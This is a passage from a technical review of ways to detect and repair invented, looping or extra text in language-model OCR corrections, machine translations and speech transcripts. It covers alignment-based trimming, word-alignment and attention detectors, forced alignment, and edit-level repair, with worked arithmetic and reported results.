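The test used 200 segments of eighteenth-century English books, each about 200 words long and with a known correct text. Six models from 2024 corrected the segments with and without the removal step. Kanerva and colleagues measured the relative reduction in character error rate, so 100% means that a model removed every error and a negative number means that it made the text worse. They set a floor of −100% for each segment so that a few very bad outputs could not dominate the average.

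| Model | Error reduction without removal | With removal | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −74.1% | 7.3% | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −57.4% | 19.5% | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −53.6% | 38.7% | 92.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.1% | 28.2% | 0.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 35.3% | 35.6% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 58.1% | 4.4 |

The Llama models appeared useless without the removal step, although their corrections were helpful. The Gemma models rarely added anything, so they gained almost nothing from the step. They also lost nothing, which suggests that it does little harm to clean output. GPT-4o sometimes added a phrase such as "Here is the corrected text:" and gained a little from the step.

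The swings are so large because the OCR text had few errors. A segment has about 1,200 characters, and at the average error rate of 7% about 85 of them are wrong. If the model removes 38.7% of the errors, 52 remain. The preamble "Here is the corrected text:" adds 28 wrong characters and reduces the improvement to about 6%. A comment of 120 characters instead brings the total to 172, more than twice the original number, and the segment gets the minimum score of −100%. The Llama models, which listed the errors they corrected, probably got this score on many segments.

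Removing unmatched text does not fix a poor correction. A seventh model, Mixtral-8x7B, still made the English text 14.9% worse after removal. On Finnish newspapers, all six open-weight models made the text worse even after removal, by 19.1% to 76.5%, and only GPT-4o improved it, by 11.9%.

This study didn't test loop removal directly. Most of the text the step removed was commentary, and Kanerva and colleagues don't report how many outputs looped. They also didn't use greedy decoding. For English, they sampled with a temperature of 0.26, top-p of 0.66 and top-k of 65, after searching 100 settings for each model. The worked example shows that the step should remove a loop that follows a complete answer, but nobody has measured how often it removes real loops.

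### Loops in the middle of the text

Local alignment ignores the ends of a text without penalty but scores everything in between. Arslan, Egecioglu and Pevzner (2001), in *A New Approach to Sequence Comparison*, called this a serious flaw of the Smith-Waterman method, because it discards poorly matching ends but keeps poorly matching middle parts. *Efficient Computation of Long Similar Subsequences* calls the result the mosaic effect, in which two very similar regions enclose a very poorly matching one.

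Suppose a model corrects part of a page, repeats itself for 200 characters, and then carries on correctly to the end. The loop is a gap with a penalty of 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5. It stays in the output if the text before it and the text after it each score more than 100.5, which takes more than 100 matching characters on each side. Otherwise, the program drops the lower-scoring side along with the loop.

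| Length of the loop | Gap penalty | Matching characters needed on each side for the loop to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 200 | 100.5 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 501 |

A loop of 1,000 characters halfway down a 2,000-character page would therefore survive the removal step.

If too little text follows the loop, the result is arguably worse. With only 80 matching characters after a 200-character loop, the alignment stops before the loop, and the step deletes both the loop and the last 80 characters of the page. A smaller example is the input "a b c d e f" with the output "a b c d c d c d e f". An alignment that crosses the loop scores 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, but "a b c d" alone scores 4, as does the final "c d e f". Whichever the program picks, it loses two correct letters.

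Arslan and colleagues proposed searching for the segments with the highest degree of similarity, such as the largest percentage of matches, instead of the highest total score. This helps a biologist who wants the best-preserved stretch of a gene. But on a page with a loop in the middle, it would favour the clean part on one side and discard the other, when an archive needs both.

### Stray matches in a comment

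Local alignment can also extend into text that has nothing to do with the page. Suppose the ferry page ends with a smudge, which the OCR software has read as "lc.auqe.ti". The model rightly leaves this out, but it adds the comment "I changed 'ifland' to 'island'." The ten characters of the smudge now have no counterpart in the corrected text, so the program pairs them with the beginning of the comment:

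| OCR text | l | c | . | a | u | q | e | . | t | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | I | c | h | a | n | g | e | d | ' | i |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Four characters match by chance, and mismatches carry no penalty. The last aligned character is the "i", so the step keeps "I changed 'i" at the end of the page.

This example has more matches than chance would normally give, but chance matches alone are enough to keep unrelated text. Two letters picked at random from English text are the same about one time in fifteen. If a model omits a garbled line of 80 characters and then writes a long comment, the program should find about five matches without opening a gap, and most of the first 80 characters of the comment will probably stay in the output.

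Loops that never end are a more serious problem. If a model copies the first half of a 2,000-character page and then repeats one sentence until it reaches the length limit, the second half of the page has no counterpart in the output. The program therefore pairs the 1,000 characters of that half with the first 1,000 characters of the loop, and about 67 of them match by chance. With a mismatch score of 0, these matches add about 67 points to the alignment score, so the program keeps about 1,000 characters of the loop.

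Smith and Waterman avoided this problem in their example by setting the mismatch score so that the average score over random sequences was zero. With four equally common letters, a match has a probability of 1/4, and a mismatch score of −1/3 balances it. For English letters, the balance is at about −1/14, so a mismatch score of 0 is slightly too high, and −1 is well below the balance point. With −1, neither the smudge nor the endless loop adds to the score, and the alignment ends where the real text does. The change lowers the score of a good correction only a little. If a 2,000-character page has 140 wrong letters and the model fixes all of them, the page still scores 1,860 − 140 = 1,720.

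### Text that the step loses or never notices

The kept region starts and ends at aligned characters, so the step can damage a word at either end. In the ferry sentence, the OCR software read "The" as "Tlie". Matching the two "T"s adds 1 point, but the gap for the extra letter in "Tlie" subtracts 1, so including the beginning doesn't raise the score. Biopython excludes stretches that score zero from the ends of a local alignment. The alignment therefore starts at the "e", and the output becomes "e ferry left at nine and reached the island by noon." The simplest fix is to extend the region to the nearest word boundary. Raising the match score to 2 would also keep the "T", but the step would then keep a 200-character loop in the middle of a page with only 51 matching characters on each side instead of 101.

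This step does not detect omitted text. If the model skips a 300-character paragraph in the middle of a page, the alignment treats it as a gap in the output, subtracts 150.5 from the score and continues. The aligned region still runs from the first character of the output to the last, so the step changes nothing. If the model leaves out the end of the page, the score does not drop, because local alignment ignores unmatched ends in both texts.

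In another experiment, Kanerva and colleagues gave the models the preceding segment as context, and the smaller models sometimes left out part of the text they were supposed to correct. The error reduction of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 13.7% to 8.4% when it saw the corrected preceding segment.

Alignment also assumes that both texts are in the same order. OCR software sometimes reads across two columns instead of down each one. If a model restores the right order, its output is good but aligns badly, because an alignment cannot go back to an earlier part of the input. The program will match one column and treat much of the other as excess text.

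### A limit on unmatched runs

Checking inside the region as well as at its ends fixes most of these failures. The alignment already lists every stretch of the output with no counterpart in the input, and vice versa. In a good correction these stretches are short, since OCR errors mostly affect single characters or words. An unmatched stretch of more than about 40 characters, not counting spaces, is worth checking. In the output it is probably a loop or an invented sentence, and in the input it is probably text that the output omitted. The check also has to include unmatched input before and after the region.

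A lower limit catches more faults but raises more false alarms. One extra copy of "reached the island by noon" adds 22 characters, so a limit of 20 catches it but a limit of 40 does not. The right limit depends on the collection, and the best way to find it is to try several on pages with known text.

Deleting an unmatched run also repairs a loop wherever the gap falls. With the input "a b c d e f" and the output "a b c d c d c d e f", an alignment of the whole text could leave unmatched the first "c d c d", the second, or the "d c d c" in between. Deleting any of the three leaves "a b c d e f".

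The alignment has to cross the loop, instead of stopping at it, before the limit on unmatched runs can remove the loop. Gotoh describes a gap penalty that rises with length up to a certain point and then stays constant, and considers it adequate for sequences with large gaps. With the penalties of Kanerva and colleagues, held constant from 39 characters on, the penalty for a gap never exceeds 20. The alignment then crosses a loop of any length if more than 20 characters match on each side of it. Aligning this way takes about one and a half times as many steps as the ordinary version.

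Standard software can get a similar result by aligning twice. Smith and Waterman's method finds the best pair of segments and then the next-best. In the small example, the first alignment might return "a b c d". The program then aligns the rest of the input, "e f", with the rest of the output, "c d c d e f", and recovers "e f". It should ignore pieces that score below about 20, because stray matches can produce such scores.

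The alignment program may pair unrelated characters as mismatches instead of leaving a long gap. The check that Kanerva and colleagues used to drop mismatched pages from their data covers this case. They moved a 100-character window along the alignment of each OCR page with its correct text and discarded the page if fewer than 10% of the characters in any window matched. They set the threshold very low because they wanted to remove only hopeless pages. Even on a badly damaged page, more than 80% of the characters should normally match the correction, so 50% would be a better starting threshold.

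Bhogale, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of Mining Audio and Text Pairs from Public Data*, needed a similar check for Indian radio broadcasts. They wanted to match each sentence of a printed transcript with the stretch of audio in which someone spoke it. A speech recogniser turned the audio into text, OCR software read the transcripts, and global alignment paired the two. The transcripts contained headers that nobody had read aloud, and the audio contained interviews that nobody had written down. Because global alignment can misplace one segment in order to improve the score of others, they tested every sentence afterwards with

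$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of one text} + \text{length of the other}}$$

and kept only the sentences above a threshold. At 0.8 they kept 6,457 of about 9,700 hours of audio, and at 0.95 they kept 3,239. Human reviewers found the alignments consistently good at the higher setting.

The ferry sentence has 55 characters, its correction has 54, and they differ by 5 edits, so $\Delta$ is 0.954, just above the stricter threshold. A measure for each sentence is easier to interpret than one for the whole page, because a single invented sentence hardly changes the page total.

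For a collection of scanned pages, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. Remove whitespace and hyphens from copies of both texts and record the original positions.
2. Align the copies locally with a match score of 1, a mismatch score of −1, and gaps that cost 1 to open and 0.5 to extend.
3. Align whatever remains of both texts before and after the region, and add any further piece that scores more than about 20.
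4. Extend the outer ends to the nearest word boundaries and cut everything outside them.
5. Cut or flag every unmatched run of more than 40 characters in the output.
6. Flag the page if the input has such a run, or if fewer than half of the characters match in any window of 100.

Each step follows from the arithmetic above or from a method that researchers have used for a related purpose, but nobody has tested the steps together. The procedure also requires the input and output to be in the same language and script, so translations need a different kind of comparison.

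### Running time

The number of steps is proportional to the length of the input times the length of the output. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo estimate that three tables make the calculation about three times slower than one, but the growth with length stays the same. Suppose a program fills 100 million cells per second on one processor core, counting the three tables as one:

| Texts | Cells | Time |
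|---|---|---|
| A page of 2,000 characters and its correction | 4 million | 0.04 seconds |
| The same page and a loop of 25,000 characters | 50 million | 0.5 seconds |
| A radio transcript of 20,000 characters and the recogniser's text | 400 million | 4 seconds |
| A book of 400,000 characters and its correction | 160 billion | 27 minutes |

Aligning ten thousand pages, 2% of them with loops, would take about eight minutes, which is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to write them. The last row shows why the program should align page by page rather than the whole book at once.

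Memory can become a problem before time does. Gotoh's method needs only two short lists of numbers and one other variable to compute the scores, but retracing the alignment requires a record for every cell. At one byte per cell, these records take 50 megabytes for the looping page and 160 gigabytes for the book. If a collection has many loops, it helps to run the repeat rule and shorten each loop to a few copies before aligning.

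## Aligning translations and speech transcripts with their sources

Character matching doesn't work on translations, which share few letters with their sources, or on transcripts, whose source is audio. A program can instead match the words of a translation to source words by meaning, and the words of a transcript to stretches of audio. Matching by meaning finds most added phrases but raises many false alarms when the additions are small. Matching to audio did only somewhat better than guessing on difficult recordings, though the method seems reasonable in principle.

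### Pairing words by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a word in its context. Multilingual models give similar embeddings to words with similar meanings, such as "ferry" and the Italian "traghetto". AwesomeAlign (Dou and Neubig, 2021) uses these embeddings to pair the words of a sentence with those of its translation. It scores the similarity of every source word to every target word, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax in both directions, and keeps a pair if both probabilities are above a threshold, 0.001 by default.

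Suppose a model translates "the ferry" as "il traghetto lento", which means "the slow ferry". With invented similarity scores:

| | il | traghetto | lento |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| ferry | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Starting from "lento", the tool gives "ferry" a probability of 0.73, because the probabilities must add up to 1 even if no source word fits. Starting from "ferry", it gives "lento" only 0.0003, because "traghetto" fits much better. "Lento" fails the test with both "ferry" and "the", so it is left unaligned. The other two words each stay aligned with their match.

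This kind of alignment has no gap penalty and ignores word order. That suits translation, where the verb may move from the middle of the sentence to the end, but it means the method can't distinguish a first copy from a second.

### CheckAlign

Vasileva and Sim's detector, CheckAlign, uses AwesomeAlign to align the source with the translation. It flags the translation if two or more consecutive words are aligned with no source word. A threshold of one word would catch more but raise too many false alarms. The Dutch translation that named North Korea just meets the threshold, with two extra words, "van Noord-Korea".

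They tested it on seven sets of translations, most of them by language models. Precision is the share of flagged translations that really contain excess text, and recall is the share of translations with excess text that the detector flags. For six of the sets and the total, the results were:

| Test set | Translations | With excess text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition data, English to Chinese, Japanese and Russian | 4,901 | 54 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
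| Older German–English system | 380 | 380 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Faults seen by the company's developers | 955 | 239 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Automatic post-editing | 44 | 22 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Artificial preambles | 695 | 695 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small additions, English to Italian | 197 | 22 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| All data | | | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Precision is necessarily perfect in two rows because every translation in those sets contains excess text. The artificial preambles, such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:", leave a long run of unaligned words and account for about 695 of the roughly 1,140 correct detections. Without them, overall precision would fall to about 0.54 and recall to about 0.57.

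CheckAlign's false alarm rate varied widely between datasets. It wrongly flagged about 7 of the 4,847 good translations in the competition data, 59 of 175 in the Italian set, and 44% in the developers' set. Human judges had given the competition examples full marks, which may have made them easier. Vasileva and Sim don't explain the difference, so anyone using the rule should first measure its false alarms on their own texts.

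### Adding a quality-estimation model

A quality-estimation model predicts how good a translation is without seeing a correct one. Language Weaver's model learned from about 850,000 sentence pairs in 29 language pairs. Vasileva and Sim trained it further on artificial examples of excess text, then flagged every translation that either it or CheckAlign marked as faulty:

| Detector | Precision, all data | Recall, all data |
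|---|---|---|
| Quality-estimation model | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| CheckAlign | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Either one | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The quality model found only a third of the faulty translations, but its flags were almost never wrong, so adding them raised both precision and recall. On 92 translations from a customer trial, the combination found every faulty one, with a precision of 0.96.

The gain wasn't uniform. On the developers' set, the quality model alone had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.54. Adding CheckAlign raised recall to 0.75 but cut precision to 0.36. On the small additions, the combination scored the same as CheckAlign alone, because the quality model found only about 4 of the 22. It therefore makes sense to record which detector raised each flag and to trust the quality model's flags much more than CheckAlign's.

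### False alarms and missed words

In the Italian set, CheckAlign found 17 of the 22 small additions and raised 59 false alarms. If one translation in a hundred had such an addition, CheckAlign would flag about 3,400 of 10,000 translations at these rates, and only 77 of those flags would be correct.

Many false alarms came from alignment errors. In one example, an English sentence says that children "get" 56 dinosaur-themed pieces, and the Italian uses "avranno a disposizione" (literally "will have at their disposal"). The aligner failed to link the whole phrase to the single English word. Other cases are hard to judge. One source text has "keeping our fingers crossed that", and the translation includes "e speriamo" ("and we hope"), which Vasileva and Sim found difficult to classify as an addition or not.

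Some flagged phrases are good translation. Human translators often spell out what foreign readers wouldn't know, a practice called explicitation, and newer language models do the same. Vasileva and Sim collected examples from 2025 translations into Italian:

| English source | Italian translation | Meaning of the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| NSW | New South Wales | the full name |
| A&E | pronto soccorso | emergency room |
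| DOJ | Dipartimento di Giustizia | Department of Justice |
| Al's | il negozio di Al | Al's shop |

Explicitation accounts for only 3 of the 59 false alarms, but the translations in that set date from 2023, and the share may be higher for current models. The flagged parts of explicitations are two or three words long, so a threshold of six or eight words would ignore them and still catch an invented sentence. Vasileva and Sim report scores only for a threshold of two.

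The rule missed five additions because each left too few words unaligned. One translation added "mozzafiato" ("breathtaking") to a view of the sea. Another began with "Per favore" ("please") where the English has "At least". Two unaligned words would have triggered the rule, so the aligner must have matched at least one of them, probably to "At least". A wrong alignment can therefore hide a real addition as well as produce a false one.

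Repetition is a bigger gap in the method. If a model translates "wait" as "aspetta" a hundred times, each copy matches "wait" well, and the alignment probability from "wait" to each copy is about 0.01. That is ten times the default threshold, so all hundred copies could count as aligned and CheckAlign would find nothing. The older German–English set contains loops, but Vasileva and Sim don't score them separately. It is safest to also run the repeat rule, or to flag any source word aligned to an implausible number of output words.

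The same alignment can also reveal missing text, since a run of unaligned source words suggests that the model skipped something. *OTTAWA* (2024) describes a word aligner designed to detect both omissions and invented text.

### Detectors for older translation models

Before language models became the standard tools for translation, researchers looked for invented text using signals from inside the translation model. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues note in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* that most of this early work covered only small networks trained for one language pair. The faults of those networks differ from those of current models.

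Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, compared the detectors on one German–English model. They had it translate 1.3 million sentences, picked 3,415 translations that various detectors flagged as suspicious, and asked professional translators to label them. Only 294 contained output detached from the source, usually called hallucinations in the field. The translators marked 86 of these as loops, 90 as strongly detached and 118 as fully detached. One fully detached translation rendered a German sentence about opening the windows and breathing deeply as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

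Methods that return only yes or no did worst. One of them counted repeated phrases and flagged a translation if its most frequent four-word phrase occurred at least two more times than the source's most frequent four-word phrase. It flagged 32 translations, all of them among the 86 loops, so it is a poor general detector but a very reliable sign of a loop.

The best detector was the average log-probability per token, which the model already computes as it translates. It did about as well as a method that compares the output with a human translation. An automatic quality-estimation model did badly on detached translations because it couldn't separate them from milder errors. If Guerreiro and colleagues had kept only the translations that this model also rated poorly, they would have lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations found by log-probability.

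Other detectors use attention, which in these models gives each output token weights over the source tokens that add up to 1. In the comparison, translations with most of this weight on the source's end token were mostly correct, although a popular idea was that models produce this pattern when they ignore the source.

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, therefore measured how unusual the attention is as a whole. They average the weights over all output tokens, which gives each source token $j$ a share $\pi_j$ of the total. Their first score compares these shares with an even spread over the $n$ source tokens:

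$$s = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| \pi_j - \frac{1}{n} \right|$$

For a source of five tokens, shares of 0.25, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15 give a score of 0.05. If the model puts 0.8 on the full stop and 0.05 on each of the other tokens, the score is 0.6.

Their second score compares the attention with that of known good translations by the same model, using a distance from optimal transport, the mathematics of rearranging material with the least work. The distance is the amount of attention that would have to move, multiplied by how many positions it would move. The detector computes it for up to 1,000 good translations of similar length and averages the four smallest. A combined detector uses the first score if it is extremely high and the second otherwise.

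The table gives the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a random hallucination above a random other translation. Guessing would score 50.

| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 83.4 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| Distance from even spread | 80.4 | 96.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Distance from good translations | 84.2 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 87.8 |
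| Combined detector | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| LaBSE (separate model) | 91.7 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |

Log-probability is weakest at detecting loops, as expected if each copy makes the next more probable. Comparison with good translations detects loops much better, though it missed some, mostly mild ones. When set to catch 90% of all hallucinations, the combined detector also flagged 47.6% of the other translations, which is far too many for automatic deletion.

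LaBSE, a model that compares the meanings of whole sentences across languages, did best overall. Vasileva and Sim found it inadequate for detecting small additions in language-model output. One extra phrase barely changes the meaning of a long sentence, so it barely affects the score.

Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) analysed the same translations in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*. They found that attention moves around the source as a correct translation is generated, but tends to stay in the same place during a hallucinated one. A score based on this difference reached 0.957 on fully detached translations, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.508 on loops. On loops, the distance of the attention from an even spread reached 0.568, and its distance from the attention in good translations reached 0.790. Attention is thus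 a good sign that a model has stopped using its source, but a much less dependable sign of repetition.

These methods are hard to apply to translations that come without attention weights. Vasileva and Sim therefore used word alignment instead of attention, since it needs only the source and the translation.

### Tying each word to a stretch of audio

Forced alignment takes a recording and a transcript and works out when each word was spoken. An acoustic model first cuts the audio into short frames and estimates, for each frame, the probability of every speech sound. The program then assigns the frames to the sounds of the transcript in order. If $p_t(c_j)$ is the probability of the transcript's $j$-th sound in frame $t$, the best score up to that point is

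$$A_{t,j} = \log p_t(c_j) + \max\bigl(A_{t-1,j},\; A_{t-1,j-1}\bigr)$$

At each frame, the program either stays on the same sound or moves on to the next sound. As when aligning two texts, it fills a table and then traces the path back from the end. Real systems also allow for silence between words.

Suppose someone says "at nine" and the transcript reads "at nine sharp". With whole words in place of sounds and invented probabilities:

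| Frame | "at" | "nine" | "sharp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The alignment is called forced because it has to include every word. The best path assigns frame 1 to "at", frames 2 and 3 to "nine" and frame 4 to "sharp", with a probability of 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.014. The transcript "at nine" would score 0.207. The invented word "sharp" stands out because it has only one frame and a probability of 0.02.

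*WhisperX* (Bain, Huh and colleagues, 2023) is a transcription system that finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, cuts them into pieces of about 30 seconds, transcribes them with Whisper, and aligns the transcript with the audio to give every word a start and end time. *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (2025) finds similar timing information in Whisper's own attention.

Timing alone can reveal invented text. The ferry sentence has 11 words and takes about four seconds to say. If a 30-second segment contains that sentence once and then silence, a transcript with 40 copies has 440 words, or 0.07 seconds per word, which is too fast for any speaker. Seven copies would pass a speed check, because they fit at a normal rate of about 150 words a minute, but forced alignment would have to place six of them on silence.

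Whisper has a similar option. According to documentation on Mintlify, it looks for words with a low probability or a very short or long duration, and skips suspicious segments surrounded by silence. Computing the word times adds about 20% to 30% to the processing time.

### Results on real recordings

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) produced the first collection of invented text in transcripts of ordinary, unaltered speech. They ran seven speech recognisers on 119 hours of English earnings calls, chose segments on which the recognisers disagreed most, and paid ten annotators to mark every word with no phonetic counterpart in the audio. Invented text appeared in the transcripts of 21.4% to 43.8% of the 3,611 segments, depending on the recogniser, and loops appeared in only 1.1% on average. Rates should be much lower on normal recordings, because these segments were hard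 to transcribe.

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, then tested detectors on the transcripts by Whisper large v3, 858 of which contained invented text. The scores are again the chance of ranking a bad transcript above a good one:

| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Characters per second | 68.2% |
| How improbable the text is under GPT-2 | 66.0% |
| Forced-alignment confidence | 60.8% |
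| Presence of phrases that Whisper often invents | 53.8% |
| Repeated five-word phrases | 50.3% |

Forced alignment did worse than dividing the number of characters by the length of the recording, probably for two reasons. The segments are difficult, with speakers from 27 countries, so the acoustic model probably gave many correct words low confidence too. Averaging confidence over a whole segment can also hide a short invented passage. If 19 correct words have a confidence of 0.88 and one invented word has 0.02, the average is still 0.84. Checking each word separately should help, but the study didn't report results for this.

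The inventions are also short and plausible. In HALAS, ten phrases accounted for an average of 55% of a recogniser's inventions, and the most common across recognisers included "you", "thank you" and "okay". In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) report that Whisper transcribed "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you.", which is not unusual in length or speed.

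No single text signal was strong, and combining them didn't solve the problem. The best classifier that combined them without a correct transcript had an F1 score, which balances precision and recall, of 37.7%. One that used only Whisper's own warning signs, including its compression test, reached 23.6%. The best detector that needs no correct transcript used the internal states of Whisper's decoder over the whole output. It scored 85% to 88% on the measure in the table, with an F1 score of 62% to 66%. Jasiński and colleagues improved on this by adding a text classifier, but that classifier compares the output with a correct transcript, so the combination can't run on new recordings.

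These results don't properly test loop detection, because only 18 of the Whisper transcripts contained a loop and the study didn't score them separately. The small number of loops is also why counting repeated phrases did no better than guessing. Forced alignment should detect loops more easily than an invented "okay", because a loop adds many words with no matching audio, but this is an inference from how the method works.

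### Attention in newer speech models

Newer recognisers combine an audio encoder with a general language model, and their attention over the audio can also be used to align the transcript with the recording. When such a model transcribes correctly, some of its attention heads move through the recording in step with the text. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) found in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* that when the model invents text, these heads stop following the recording and their attention returns to its start.

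They trained a simple classifier on four attention measures, such as how much the model attends to the audio compared with its own earlier output. The training data consisted of 40,000 recordings of speeches in the European Parliament, in four languages. Their measure was average precision over all levels of recall, and guessing would score about 0.03 on the parliamentary test set:

| Model and recordings | Best signal from token probabilities | Attention classifier |
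|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-3B, parliament | 0.44 | up to 0.69 |
| Qwen-2-Audio, parliament | 0.49 | up to 0.58 |
| Voxtral-3B, telephone calls | 0.59 | up to 0.64 |
| Qwen-2-Audio, telephone calls | 0.69 | up to 0.61 |

On the noisy telephone calls, the classifier flagged at least two thirds of Qwen-2-Audio's transcripts, although only about a fifth contained invented text. It also failed when the same models translated speech instead of transcribing it, with scores of 0.15 and 0.08. Training it on translations raised both to 0.44. A detector of this kind therefore needs training for each model and task. The automatic labelling also missed more than half of the hallucinations that people had marked.

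Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, use attention while the model generates the transcript. At each step, their method considers only tokens at least 55% as probable as the top one, and picks the token that best fits the audio the model is attending to. Across four recognisers, it removed 39% to 57% of the failures found by an automatic judge, which included loops, unwanted translations and missing speech. However, only 28.8% of the affected transcripts became faithful, and 52.0% contained ordinary recognition errors instead.

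The 55% limit works like the cut-off in min-p sampling, so once the token that continues a loop has a probability above about 0.65, no other token can be chosen. The method might still prevent a loop from starting, but Kuang and colleagues don't report separate results for loops.

### Comparing two transcripts

If two recognisers transcribe the same recording, local alignment can compare their outputs letter by letter, and a long run of words that appears in only one of them is suspect. The comparison needs no attention weights or acoustic model, but it does require a second transcription.

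The choice of the second recogniser matters, because recognisers often invent the same things. In HALAS, 13 phrases were on all seven systems' lists of inventions. The inventions of three OpenAI Whisper versions were especially alike, with similarity scores above 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nvidia's Parakeet differed most from the others. Parakeet is therefore a better check on a Whisper transcript than another version of Whisper, although a "thank you" that both systems invent would still go undetected.

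## Repairing flagged output and testing the whole procedure

A program can respond to a flagged page by cutting the excess, going back to the input text, or rerunning the page with different settings. The right choice depends mostly on whether the model finished the page before it went wrong.

| Response | Safe when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the excess | the output reached the end of the input | losing text the model never got to |
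| Restore the input | always, in the sense that the page gets no worse | keeping the OCR errors |
| Run the page again | the new output passes the same checks | accepting a fault the checks miss |

### Cutting the excess and resuming after a loop

The alignment step of Kanerva and colleagues removes a preamble or a tail and leaves the answer intact, provided that the model finished the page. If the output looped until it hit the length limit, the model usually didn't finish. To check, the program finds the last input character that has a counterpart in the output. If at most about 40 characters of the page come after it, the model reached the end and the cut is safe.

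Suppose a page has 2,000 characters, and the model corrects the first 1,200 and then repeats "reached the island by noon" until it hits the limit. The last matched input character is number 1,200. Cutting alone would leave an output that reads well but lacks 40% of the page. The program can resume instead:

1. Cut the output after its last matched character.
2. Go back to the nearest sentence or line end before that point, in both texts.
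3. Send the model the rest of the input as a new request, with a new length limit.
4. Join the two outputs and run all the checks on the result.

The new request should leave out the loop, because each copy makes another more likely. Other mistakes in the earlier output also make what follows less accurate. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) gave more than 50 models tasks with one correct long answer, such as writing out the complement of a DNA sequence. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time.

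That could mean only that a model that makes many early mistakes is bad at the task. Amit and colleagues therefore changed earlier items in the DNA answers and had the model regenerate the next item. Making correct items wrong lowered its accuracy more than fixing wrong ones raised it. The test used DNA sequences, not scanned pages, but the result is a reason to resume from text that has passed the checks, or with no earlier output in the context.

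If the second run loops at the same place, a smudge probably caused the loop. The program can then keep the OCR text of that line and resume after it.

The procedure depends on a sound alignment. The mismatch score should be −1 so that chance matches with the loop don't make an unfinished page look complete. Pages with a refrain need a manual check, because the alignment may match the wrong copy.

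### Keeping the OCR text

The simplest way to restore a page is to discard the model's output and keep the OCR text. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports on four teams that corrected English, French and German newspapers and books from the 17th to the 20th century. One team accepted an output only if it was between 0.35 and 2.8 times as long as the input. It retried up to twice, then kept the OCR text if no output passed. These bounds catch only gross failures, since a page could lose 60% of its text and still pass.

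Replacing flagged output with the input loses least on clean pages, where a model has few errors to fix and could damage a lot of correct text. On the competition's cleanest set, German books with an error rate of 0.40%, unfiltered rewrites raised the rate to 0.88% with Qwen3-8B and 1.48% with Mistral-Small-24B.

### EditVeto: restoring one change at a time

Restoring a whole page also throws away the good corrections. EditVeto, which Fonseca Cacho published in November 2026, decides about each change separately:

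1. A language model rewrites the whole passage.
2. A program finds the smallest set of single-character edits that turns the OCR text into the rewrite, and joins neighbouring edits into blocks.
3. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, the gate, reads each block with 60 characters of context on either side and the proposed replacement. It estimates the probability that the change is an improvement.
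4. Blocks that score above a threshold of about 0.5 stay. All others go back to the OCR text.

Suppose the OCR text is "Tlie ferry had no connexion with the railway" and the rewrite is "The ferry had no connection with the railway". The rewrite changes two blocks, "li" to "h" and "x" to "ct". The gate should accept the first change and reject the second, because "connexion" is an old spelling and not an OCR error. If the gate rejects every block, the output is the original OCR text.

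Having a model repair only the spots where errors were located can increase the error rate. Fonseca Cacho tested this with Qwen3-8B, using exact error locations taken from the correct text, which a real system would not have. The error rate rose from 2.75% to 5.62%. In many cases the model returned the faulty text followed by words from the context to its right. When the same model rewrote whole passages and a program undid every change outside the known error locations, the rate fell to 2.29%, compared with 2.47% when no changes were undone.

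The gate learned from about 160,000 blocks in rewrites by Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. To label a block, a program applied only that change to the OCR text and checked whether the text moved closer to the correct version. Fonseca Cacho then froze the gate and ran it on the competition's 590 scored passages. The competition measures errors with the character match error rate,

$$\text{cMER} = \frac{S + D + I}{H + S + D + I}$$

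where $H$ is the number of matching characters and $S$, $D$ and $I$ are substitutions, deletions and insertions. Its second measure, the preference score, is the share of passages that improved minus the share that got worse. The uncorrected OCR text has an error rate of 2.26% and a preference score of 0.

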